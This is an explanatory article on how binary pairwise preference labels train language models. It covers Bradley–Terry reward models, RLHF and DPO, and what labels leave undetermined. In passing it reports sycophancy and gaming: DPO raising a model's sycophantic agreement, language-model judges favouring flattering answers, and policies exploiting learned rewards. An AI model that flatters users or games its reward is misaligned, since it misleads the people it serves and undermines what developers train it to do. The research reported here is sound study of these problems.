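# What binary pairwise preference labels can and cannot convey when training language models

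## How a pairwise label becomes a training signal

A large language model assigns probabilities to text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of writing, after which it can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. Further training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant. Some of this training uses examples of good answers, and some uses problems whose solutions a program can check. Neither helps much with judging whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is reasonable, so developers often use *preference labels* for these qualities. To produce a label, a person, or increasingly another model, picks the better of two answers to the same prompt.

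The simplest pairwise label is binary. It records which of two answers a reader preferred, but not by how much, why, or whether another reader would have chosen differently. Developers train on tens or hundreds of thousands of these labels, and what a model can learn from them depends on the calculation that turns each label into a change in the model.

For example, a parent asks a chatbot to explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue. Answer A is three plain sentences about sunlight bouncing around in the air. Answer B is a correct paragraph on Rayleigh scattering. An annotator reads both and clicks A, and that choice is the label.

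### Why annotators compare instead of scoring

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the statistical model behind most of this work in 1952, to rank items that judges had compared two at a time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces one of the model's central equations further back to Zermelo. The same idea underlies chess ratings, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

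Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the method to modern neural networks, though not yet to language. They trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. A contractor watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, called them equal, or declared them impossible to compare. Contractors took three to five seconds on average. The database stored both clips and their weights, with all the weight on the preferred clip or half on each for a tie. The database excluded pairs that the contractor could not compare.

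"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons mainly because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. The paper reported this from experience and did not measure it. It did test which format makes better training data when there is no human error, using a simulated annotator with access to the true reward. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so widely that a network struggled to predict them. On Atari, neither format was consistently better. The original case for comparisons was therefore partly practical, and the paper did not show that scores carry less information.

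In the first work on training language models with preference labels, in 2019, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose among four completions rather than two (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*). Stiennon and colleagues switched to pairs in 2020 for summaries, and developers of general chat assistants followed.

### From the label to a reward

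The Bradley–Terry model supposes that every answer *y* to a prompt *x* has a *reward* r(x, y), a number that scores it. Annotators usually pick the answer with the higher reward, and they do so more reliably as the gap widens:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Suppose the plain answer about the sky has a reward of 3 and the technical one a reward of 1. The difference is 2, and σ(2) is 0.88, so the model predicts that annotators will choose the plain answer 88% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%.

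Rewards of 103 and 101 would also give 88%, because the formula uses only the difference between them. The scores therefore have no natural zero. This affects the results in *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which scored three public datasets with one reward model. The winning answers averaged 17.06 in one dataset and −4.23 in another, and the paper warns against ranking the datasets by these averages.

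Nobody observes the rewards, so developers train a network to estimate them. This *reward model* is usually a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Write y⁺ for the answer that won and y⁻ for the one that lost. Training then minimises the average over the dataset of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

The loss is small when the reward model already gave the chosen answer a high probability. If the model starts with equal scores for both sky answers, the loss on our label is 0.69, and a training step raises A's score and lowers B's with a strength of 0.5. Once A's score is 2 higher than B's, the model gives A a probability of 0.88, so the loss falls to 0.13 and the strength to 0.12. If an annotator then chose B, the loss would be 2.13, and the step would push the scores the other way with a strength of 0.88. With 88 labels for A and 12 for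 B, the pushes in each direction almost exactly cancel at a gap of 2.

When a pair has only one vote, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows. The rest of the dataset and any limits the developers place on training stop the gap from growing indefinitely. The figure of 2 is thus an estimate of how often people would agree, and the network has to infer it largely from labels on similar pairs.

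The formula also implies that annotators almost never make mistakes when the difference in scores is large. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that their contractors responded at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring option is about 84% for a difference of 2 and never exceeds 95%. The standard preference loss for language models does not include this correction.

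### From the reward to the policy

A reward model only grades answers. The second stage changes the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of the *policy*: for each prompt, a probability distribution π over possible answers. In *two-stage RLHF*, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

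The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for drifting from the *reference model* π_ref, the model before preference training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's answers, and β sets the penalty's weight. (Halpern and colleagues write β for the inverse of this weight, so a large β in their survey means a weak penalty.) Without the penalty, the policy could start producing strange answers on which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

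Text comes in discrete tokens, so developers cannot simply differentiate this objective. Instead, they sample answers from the policy, score them, and make the high-scoring ones more probable, usually with an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation).

The objective does have an exact solution on paper. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built their method on it. For each prompt, define the distribution

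$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x)·e^{r(x,y)/β} over all possible answers, the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A few lines of algebra turn the objective for that prompt into

$$-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The second term does not depend on π. The first is at most zero and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the best possible policy.

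The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and shifts them towards high-reward answers. Suppose the two sky answers are the only possible ones, the reference model gives the plain one 25% and the technical one 75%, their rewards are 2 and 0, and β is 1. We multiply 0.25 by e², which gives 1.85, and leave 0.75 unchanged. Dividing both by their sum, Z = 2.60, gives new probabilities of 71% and 29%. If the reference model had started at 50% each, the plain answer would have ended at 88%, which equals its share of the votes, though the two match only when β is 1.

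With a smaller β, the same 88% preference shifts the odds of A against B further. The odds grow by a factor of e^{2/β}, which is about 7 at β = 1 and about 55 at β = 0.5, the value that Rafailov and colleagues used for summaries. At their default of 0.1, the factor is roughly 485 million. Even a factor that large requires only a small change per token when the answers are long. If each answer has 200 tokens, it is enough for the probability of each token to rise by about 5% in A and fall by a similar amount in B.

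### Removing the reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) runs this solution backwards. If a reward determines the best policy, then a policy determines the reward for which it would be best. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

For the sky answers, the first term is 1.05 for A (the log of 0.71/0.25) and −0.95 for B. The second term is 0.95 for both, so the two terms add up to the rewards of 2 for A and 0 for B.

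The obstacle is Z(x). A real prompt has an astronomical number of possible answers, and nobody can add them all up. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and a binary label compares two answers to the *same* prompt. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right)$$

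The unknown reward has disappeared, and what remains are probabilities that a language model can compute. Rafailov and colleagues then put the policy under training, π_θ, in the place of π*, and fitted it to the labels exactly as one would fit a reward model. In DPO, the *implicit reward* of an answer *y* is r̂(y) = β log(π_θ/π_ref), where both probabilities are those of *y* given the prompt. The DPO loss on a label is

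$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y^+) - \hat r(y^-)\big)$$

Processing one label takes four log-probabilities, one for each answer under the policy and under the reference model, and the policy generates no new text during training. Developers can use the same labelled pairs to train a reward model or to run DPO, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) sets out.

A training step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. Its strength is β times the probability that the implicit rewards currently give to the wrong order. Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every label starts with a weight of one half, whether the winner was far better or the two responses were nearly identical. The weight then shrinks for pairs that the policy already orders correctly. In the sky example, it has fallen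 to 0.12 by the time the policy reaches 71%. Rafailov and colleagues found that a cruder version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

### What the equivalence assumes

DPO and two-stage RLHF produce the same policy only under certain conditions. One condition is that annotators choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes, with a single reward function generating all the labels. Halpern and colleagues call the model *correctly specified* when this holds. When it doesn't, the formula still returns a reward, but not one that generated anyone's choices.

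The policy must also be able to represent any distribution over answers. Rafailov and colleagues derived the exact solution for a "general non-parametric policy class", in which the probability of each answer can move freely. They proved that DPO loses no generality in this setting, because every reward function, up to a constant added per prompt, corresponds to exactly one policy if β is positive and the reference model gives every answer some probability. A real network has a fixed set of parameters, and a training step that changes one answer's probability changes many others, so the network may not be able to represent π*.

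With unlimited labels on all the relevant pairs, DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model recover the same reward differences. With finite labels, both must extrapolate to answers that nobody compared, and nothing in the derivation makes them extrapolate the same way. A reward model can score the new answers that the policy generates during reinforcement learning, while DPO works from a fixed list of pairs. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report a theorem by Song and colleagues that DPO is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the data cover the answers of every policy it might consider, while for online reinforcement learning it is enough to cover those of the best policy. They add that DPO enforces the KL penalty only at the optimum, not earlier in training. These assumptions fail in practice, which affects both the reward that DPO fits and the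 probabilities it produces.

DPO and PPO optimise the same objective, but DPO did better in the first experiments. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and compared methods over 22 runs. At every distance from the reference model, DPO earned more reward than PPO, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier. Both methods would have earned the same reward if they had optimised the objective perfectly, so the difference must come from how well each one optimises. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO beat human-written references about 61% of the time and PPO 57%. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. None of these models had more than 6 billion parameters.

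### Where pairwise labels go in 2026

Post-training now uses both preference labels and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether a math answer matches the correct one or code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a practitioners' guide, gives the order of training as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (imitating good answers), preference tuning, and then RLVR.

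Developers order the training stages differently, and Amazon's open Rufus-Air recipe puts RLHF last of eight. Chang and colleagues reason that a policy can exploit a learned reward more easily than a unit test, so it should train against a learned reward for as little time as possible. They also chose reinforcement learning over DPO so that the reward would apply to the policy's own answers. The RLHF stage raised the model's win rate from 83% to 89% on a benchmark of hard open-ended prompts, and from 39% to 53% on creative writing. The scores they monitored on mathematics and instruction following changed by at most 1.3 points. The stage worked less well on prompts with complex constraints, because the reward model's scores did not reliably reflect whether an answer met them. In 2026, developers roughly follow this division, using programs to grade what they can and preferences for much of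 the rest.

For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA ran RLVR and RLHF together, sending each sample to a checking program or a reward model as appropriate. It also trained a separate "alignment teacher", mainly by RLHF and with newly collected preference data, and distilled it into the larger of the two models. The reward model is *generative*, meaning that it is a language model that writes out its judgement. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which such models generalise better than traditional Bradley–Terry ones. Generative reward models can still use pairwise comparisons. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the generative model compares every pair of answers that the policy samples for a prompt, so a model trained on human comparisons now makes most of the comparisons.

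DPO is also still used, mainly in open models. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, places it between supervised fine-tuning and RLVR. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports that DPO on one of Olmo 3's datasets at first made the model less accurate, and helped only after the developers switched off two mechanisms that balance work between parts of the network. OpenAI sells DPO as a service, which the experiments in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used to fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini on 438 pairs, with β values from 0.05 to 2.

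Many of the labels in these datasets did not come from annotators. *Olmo 3* uses "delta learning", which pairs an answer from a strong model with one from a much weaker model and marks the strong model's answer as the winner. In the reasoning data that Instella-MoE reused, the winning answers come from a 32-billion-parameter model and the losing answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) counts 125,000 delta-learning pairs in Olmo 3's DPO stage, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 from longer conversations. The DPO loss treats all of these pairs the same way. The same study found that DPO more than doubled the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement, which means agreeing with the user regardless of merit. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone produced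 more sycophantic agreement than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone.

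## What binary labels determine and what they leave open

Suppose that annotators do choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and that developers can collect as many labels as they like on each pair. The share of votes then gives the reward difference exactly, because the formula also runs backwards:

$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) = \log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x)}{P(B \text{ beats } A \mid x)}$$

If 88% of annotators prefer the plain answer about the sky, the odds in its favour are a little over 7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of those odds is about 2.

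Reward differences add up along a chain of comparisons. Take a third answer, C, which wrongly explains that the sky reflects the sea. If 73% of annotators prefer B to C, then B's reward is 1 higher than C's, so A's must be 3 higher than C's. The model predicts that 95% would choose A over C, even if nobody compares them. Developers therefore need only enough labels for a chain of comparisons to link all the answers, not a label on every pair. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) expresses this condition as a connected comparison graph.

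A single label gives only the order of two answers (*ordinal* information), but a large collection of labels can also give the size of the differences between answers (*cardinal* information). Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, proved this for the Bradley–Terry model, in which annotators pick each answer with a probability proportional to a hidden weight. Given labels on every possible pair, the reward function that minimises the loss equals the logarithm of the weights, plus a constant. They also trained a small network on 32,768 random pairs labelled by a simulated annotator with a two-peaked preference for numbers between −10 and 10. The network's rewards reproduced the shape of both peaks.

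Showing that labels determine the rewards is harder for text than for points on a number line. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) credits Ford with establishing, in 1957, the conditions under which labels determine rewards. That theory suits tournaments, in which the same players meet repeatedly. According to the paper, it does not carry over directly to reward models, where a single network has to score every answer to every prompt.

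Even in the ideal case, the unit of these reward differences is a convention. Suppose an annotator chooses A over B with probability σ(k(r(x,A) − r(x,B))), where *k* is *choice sharpness*, or how reliably the annotator picks the answer with the higher reward. Doubling every reward and halving k leaves every probability unchanged. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) makes this point using a choice temperature, 1/k. Standard training sets k to 1, so labels from more careful annotators would produce a larger reward difference for the same two answers.

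### No common scale across prompts

Labels leave something larger than the unit open when there is more than one prompt. Take any reward function r, choose any number c(x) for each prompt, and define a new reward r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For every label,

$$r'(x,y^+) - r'(x,y^-) = \big(r(x,y^+) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y^-) + c(x)\big) = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$$

The loss on a label depends on the rewards only through this difference, so r and r′ give the same loss on every label and the same average over the dataset. Collecting more labels therefore does not help distinguish r from r′.

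Suppose a second prompt asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and its two answers have rewards of 2 and 0. Adding 50 to both rewards doesn't change the loss, but it makes the worse answer about medicines score far above the better answer about the sky. The labels don't determine how answers to different prompts should rank against each other, because they only compare answers to the same prompt. Both pairs have a reward difference of 2, but this means that annotators agree equally often on the two pairs, not that the two improvements matter equally.

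In practice, a trained network's offsets are not arbitrary. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) scored a pool of answers to 378 prompts, kept the top 30% across all prompts, and checked the human ratings of those answers on a scale from 0 to 4. It then subtracted from each score the reward model's average score on other answers to the same prompt, which preserves every ranking within a prompt and removes much of the offset, and repeated the selection. For the three reward models trained on pairwise preferences, the average rating of the selected answers fell by between 0.15 and 0.33 points, so their raw scores had evidently carried some information about which prompts had better answers. The loss does not reward accurate offsets, so this information probably comes from using the same network, with the same learned criteria for quality, on every prompt.

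Giving a model direct information about the offset improves its choices across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched models on human ratings, with and without each prompt's average rating as a target. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model without the averages ranked answers to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%). But the model with the averages selected answers from the pool that were rated 0.12 points higher. Accuracy within a prompt, which most reward model benchmarks measure, did not predict which model would choose better across prompts.

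### Size appears only as disagreement

Within a prompt, the size of a difference comes entirely from the minority vote. When almost everyone agrees, there is very little minority to count, as the Bradley–Terry formula shows:

| Reward difference | Share choosing the better answer | Chance that 100 labels all favour it | Labels per expected dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.08% | 0.0003% | 8 |
| 4 | 98.20% | 16% | 56 |
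| 7 | 99.91% | 91% | about 1,100 |
| 14 | 99.9999% | 99.99% | about 1.2 million |

A developer who collects 100 labels on a pair of answers with a reward difference of 7, and 100 more on a pair with a difference of 14, will usually get two unanimous results. Unanimity is evidence against small differences, since it would happen only about 5% of the time at a difference of 3.5. But it sets no upper limit, because it is likely at 7, 14 and 70 alike. In training with a KL penalty of β = 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 1,100 for a difference of 7, and by 1.2 million for a difference of 14.

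Annotator errors make the problem worse. If annotators respond at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed their contractors did, the preference rates for differences of 7 and 14 become 94.9% and 95.0%. Even tens of thousands of labels on each pair would not reliably distinguish the two differences, because nearly all the labels favoring the lower-scored response now come from random responses.

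Annotators can also agree strongly when little is at stake. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without a typo to the same answer with one, and nearly every doctor will prefer a safe dose to a dangerous one. Both pairs look the same in the labels. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the strength of a preference would change a decision. A system must choose between an action that usually goes well but is occasionally catastrophic and one that is reliably mediocre. Knowing the order of the three outcomes is not enough to decide. If the good outcome is only slightly better than the mediocre one, the safe action may be best, but if it is much better, it could justify the risk.

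### One vote per pair

Developers usually collect only one label per pair, so the network has to infer sizes by treating similar pairs as repetitions of each other.

Networks trained on the same binary labels can estimate different sizes of preference, depending on which pairs they treat as alike. In a hypothetical dataset, an annotator labels 50 requests for an explanation once each, choosing the plain answer over the technical one in 44 cases. A network that treats all 50 pairs as one kind will estimate an 88% preference and a difference of 2. If 25 of the requests came from parents asking on behalf of small children, the plain answer might have won all of these and 19 of the 25 from adults asking for themselves. A network that distinguishes the two groups will then estimate a difference of about 1.2 for the adults and a much larger one for the parents, limited only by the constraints on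 its training. A network that memorises each pair separately will keep increasing the size of all 50 differences, including the six that favour the technical answer.

This generalisation can work well, but it can also fail in ways the labels don't show. Accuracy on held-out pairs measures only whether the model ranks the two responses correctly, so a model can score well even if the sizes of the differences it predicts are badly wrong.

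Kaufmann and colleagues tried to recover the strength of preferences from information that annotation software can collect anyway, such as how long an annotator took to decide. People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, but some people are also faster than others, so the method ranks comparisons by speed only within a group, such as the labels from one annotator. It then trains the reward model to assign a larger reward difference between the two responses when the decision was faster. When a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

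In experiments with simulated choices and response times, the method matched a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full dataset while using 61–83% of the data. Shuffling the response times removed the advantage, so the gain came from the information in the times and not from the new loss. Knowing how strong preferences are also helps predict the order of pairs that nobody has compared: if A is far better than C but only slightly better than B, then B must be better than C. However, the simulations assumed that faster choices reflect stronger preferences, and an annotator may also decide quickly because an answer is short.

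### The missing reason

The label on the sky answers also leaves open why the annotator chose A. Answer A is shorter, has no technical terms, suits a six-year-old, and mentions sunlight first. Any of these could explain the choice, and each would teach a model to do something different on the next prompt. If the model learned to give shorter answers, it would give the wrong kind of answer to a physics student who wanted the derivation.

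In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested which features reward models had picked up. They took answers to 100 questions per feature and had a language model rewrite them to add padding, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, or vagueness, one at a time. Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote served as the human preference. The four reward models tested had all learned from the same public preference dataset. On average, they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of all pairs, and on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12) and clearly positively with a reward model's choices (+0.36).

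Small imbalances in the training data may be part of the explanation. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. They may have liked the jargon, or the answers with jargon may have been more informed. The label is the same in both cases, and a network can lower its loss by learning to favor either jargon or informed answers. The figure for list formatting was 65.5%, and the reward models matched people's preferences most closely on that feature, so a feature that a model picks up from the data is not always a mistake.

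The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of individual pairs. When Bharadwaj and colleagues prompted language models to act as judges, the models chose the flattering version 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Developers who replace human annotators with such judges could therefore introduce a preference for flattery that was absent from the human labels.

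One remedy keeps the binary label and changes the pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, rewrote the losing answer to add it, and trained the reward models to score the original winner above the rewritten answer. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points). Disagreement rose by about 4 points for flattery and 5 for list formatting, which the models had not favoured more than people did. The method requires developers to know in advance which feature is causing trouble and to be right that it is undesirable.

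Developers can also search a dataset for features they did not think of in advance. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) did this with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a complicated numerical representation into a small number of simpler features. It applied them to the difference between the two answers in each pair. A language model then described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much the feature changed an answer's chance of winning, controlling for length. An average of four active features per pair captured about two-thirds of a full reward model's predictive signal.

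In Community Alignment, one of seven datasets that Movva and colleagues studied, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 percentage points. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with the question, so the annotators were apparently rejecting irrelevant content. Hostility to environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to give lower scores to answers that emphasise sustainability, even when a user asks how to reduce a factory's emissions.

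The study also distinguishes the preferences that annotators express from those that a dataset could measure. If both answers in every pair take a secular view of a moral question, the labels can't show whether people wanted a religious one. Two datasets whose annotators received the same instructions differed greatly in this respect. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and varied mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model, prompted to give four answers with diverse values, and varied much more in content. The preferences a model can learn from labels therefore depend on how developers generate the answers.

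Some Community Alignment annotators also wrote down their reasons. For 60.4% of these explanations, at least one of the features active in the pair matched what the annotator wrote, compared with 33.3% for features chosen at random from the inactive ones. Movva and colleagues point out that the features correlate with the choices but are not proven to cause them.

### Asking for the reason

A more direct remedy is to collect the reason along with the choice. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) used a game in which people choose between mushrooms that differ in six features, such as colour, smell and weight. They asked people which mushroom was better overall and which was better on each feature. They also asked people to describe what mattered to the choice, and assumed that any feature a person didn't mention did not matter.

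That assumption lets the algorithm derive extra comparisons from a single answer. Suppose someone prefers a mushroom with feature values (0, 1) to one with values (10, 2), and mentions only the first feature. The second feature is then treated as irrelevant, so the preference should hold if the mushrooms swap their values for it, and the algorithm can add the comparison of (0, 2) with (10, 1) without asking again. In simulations and with real participants, this approach learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than binary labels alone. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered, which is also when a choice without an explanation could be attributed to the most irrelevant features.

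The study divided 36 people equally among three formats. Those who answered a question about every feature found the task harder and took longer than those who only chose a mushroom. Those who also wrote descriptions showed no significant increase in time or difficulty, but with 12 people per group the study could easily have missed one. The participants worked from a scoring rule the experimenters gave them, so they knew exactly why they preferred each mushroom.

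This method is harder to apply to chatbot answers. A program can swap the weights of two mushrooms, but Peng and colleagues note that it may be hard to swap a property such as toxicity between two texts. The method also assumes that the total reward is a weighted sum of separate features. Jargon doesn't fit this assumption because its value depends on the reader.

### When annotators do not follow the assumed model

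All the inferences from votes to rewards depend on the rule the annotator uses to choose. Dumoulin and colleagues give the extreme example of a simulated annotator whose ideal text comes from a language model trained only on long sentences. If the annotator chooses in proportion to each sentence's total probability, short sentences beat long ones 97% of the time, because every additional word lowers the total. If the annotator adjusts for length, short sentences win only 5% of the time. The annotator's taste is the same in both cases, so a developer who assumes the wrong rule could infer nearly the opposite preference.

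A more ordinary reason people depart from the model is limited attention. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of a choice as the reward difference multiplied by an attention factor, plus a default tendency such as a liking for familiar formats. A 50–50 vote can then mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better in a way readers rarely notice. For example, a confident answer with a subtle factual error might lose badly if annotators checked it, but tie if they didn't. Xing proves that choice rates alone cannot separate reward, attention and defaults, however many labels are collected.

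Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most annotators prefer the better answer in every pair. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but the difference between the second and the third is much easier to see than the other differences. In a version of Xing's example, 60% of annotators prefer the best answer to the middle one, 60% prefer the best to the worst, and 88% prefer the middle to the worst. No set of Bradley–Terry rewards produces all three rates. The closest fit gives the middle answer about 1.11, the best answer about 0.98 and the worst 0. The middle answer ranks first because annotators prefer it to the worst answer by such a wide margin.

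Real votes show some of this inconsistency. Xing analysed about 15,000 decisive votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous answers. If a single score per model explained the votes, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons would add up to zero, apart from sampling noise. Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation unexplained, compared with an average of 2.5% from noise alone. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. This is evidence against a single score, but the departure is small. It also does not show that attention caused the inconsistency, because combining votes from different people and prompts can create the same pattern.

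Developers can respond by changing the statistical model or how annotators choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests the second approach in a grid game where a vehicle loses a point for every move, collects coins, and earns 50 points for reaching a goal. The usual assumption is that people prefer the stretch of driving that earned more points. Without instruction, participants' choices better fitted a rule of favouring the stretch with fewer bad decisions, even if it ended before the vehicle reached the goal.

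Showing participants the relevant quantity beside each path, or teaching them to calculate it, moved their choices significantly towards whichever rule the researchers wanted. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices significantly towards the points rule. Asking about better decision-making produced no significant shift towards the decision rule, which people already tended to follow. Each group in the training and wording experiments had only 9 or 10 people.

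When participants followed a rule more closely, their labels usually produced better reward functions, but not always. Compared with the untrained group, participants who had learned to count points followed that rule more closely, yet their labels produced worse reward functions. When participants moved to a new game after training, those who had learned the points rule still applied it, while those who had learned the harder decision rule did not, possibly because they were tired. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the rules they compared largely coincide when an annotator judges a single chatbot answer. They expect their methods to be most useful for training language models on tasks with many steps.

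## Choosing between improvements to different prompts

Developers release one model, and it has to answer every prompt. The model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a training step that improves an answer about medicine can make an answer about poetry worse. The KL penalty also discourages drift from the reference model on every prompt, so developers have to decide which answers are most worth changing. If training could change each answer independently, binary labels would be enough to find the best model, which would give the preferred answer to every prompt.

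A small example shows how binary labels can leave out the relative importance of improvements to different prompts. Suppose there are two prompts with two possible answers each, and the reference model gives every answer 50% of the time. On the first prompt, avoiding a dangerous medical error is worth 10. On the second, avoiding a spelling mistake is worth 0.2. If developers train on these true values with β = 1, the best policy gives the dangerous answer about 0.005% of the time and the misspelt one 45% of the time. Suppose they instead train on labels, and 88% of annotators prefer the better answer on both prompts. The fitted reward difference is then 2 for each prompt, and the policy gives each of the worse answers 12% of the time. The two policies have similar total divergences from the reference model (0.70 and 0.66), but half of the second policy's divergence comes from the spelling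 prompt.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example that compares two models. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while Model B improves the spelling and style of the answers to two others. Each improvement counts as one win, so B wins on two prompts out of three. If the medical correction is worth 100 and the other improvements are worth 0.2 each, A is much better overall.

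Whitfill and Slocum also looked for trade-offs in an actual DPO run by tracking the loss on 100 validation pairs. The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than they started with. They conclude that DPO trades some prompts off against others without any information about which ones matter. Part of the increase may simply come from disagreement between people. When people disagree about a pair, the dataset sometimes contains the minority's label, and the loss on that label rises as the model correctly learns the majority's view.

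### A theorem with a two-prompt proof

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only binary labels can always select the best feasible model, however many labels it has. By "feasible" they mean models that the network can represent and that stay close enough to the pretrained one. (A KL penalty has the same effect as a hard limit on the distance.)

The proof needs only two feasible models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt, and Model 2 gives the better answer to the second. Two developers can agree about which answer is better on each prompt but still prefer different models. One prefers Model 1 because they care more about the first prompt, while the other prefers Model 2 because they care more about the second. They would produce the same labels, since they agree on every pair of answers. An algorithm that receives the same labels must return the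 same model, so one developer will get the model they consider worse.

The proof is this short because the theorem rules out so little. It shows that no algorithm is right for every possible set of priorities, but not how often a given algorithm will be wrong or how serious its errors will be. It also concerns only a single developer's preferences, not disagreement between annotators. Those preferences must satisfy some standard axioms from decision theory, such as transitivity, which imply that a model's value is the sum over prompts of the average reward of its answers.

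Binary labels don't give the rewards for different prompts a common zero, but a developer comparing models by this sum doesn't need one. Every model has to answer every prompt, so adding a constant to one prompt's rewards changes every model's total by the same amount. The missing information that matters is the size of the differences between answers, which the developer needs in the same unit for all prompts.

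Repeated labels could supply those sizes if annotators make more mistakes on close calls. Suppose the medical correction has a reward difference of 4 and each of the two style improvements has a difference of 1.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 98% of annotators choose the corrected medical answer and 82% choose each of the better-written ones. The developer can convert these rates back into reward differences and add them up, which gives 4 for Model A and 3 for Model B. This works for any number of prompts if there are enough labels and annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The theorem doesn't apply in this case because its proof assumes that the two developers' labels are identical, and here they would differ.

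However, this method works only if annotators have the same choice sharpness on every prompt. If they notice style twice as reliably as medical accuracy, the better-written answers will each get 95% of the votes. The estimated differences for style then rise to 3 each, and Model B wins 6 to 4. Annotators probably do notice some kinds of difference more easily than others. Developers also can't observe the vote rates, because most pairs have only one label.

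### Putting a price on an improvement

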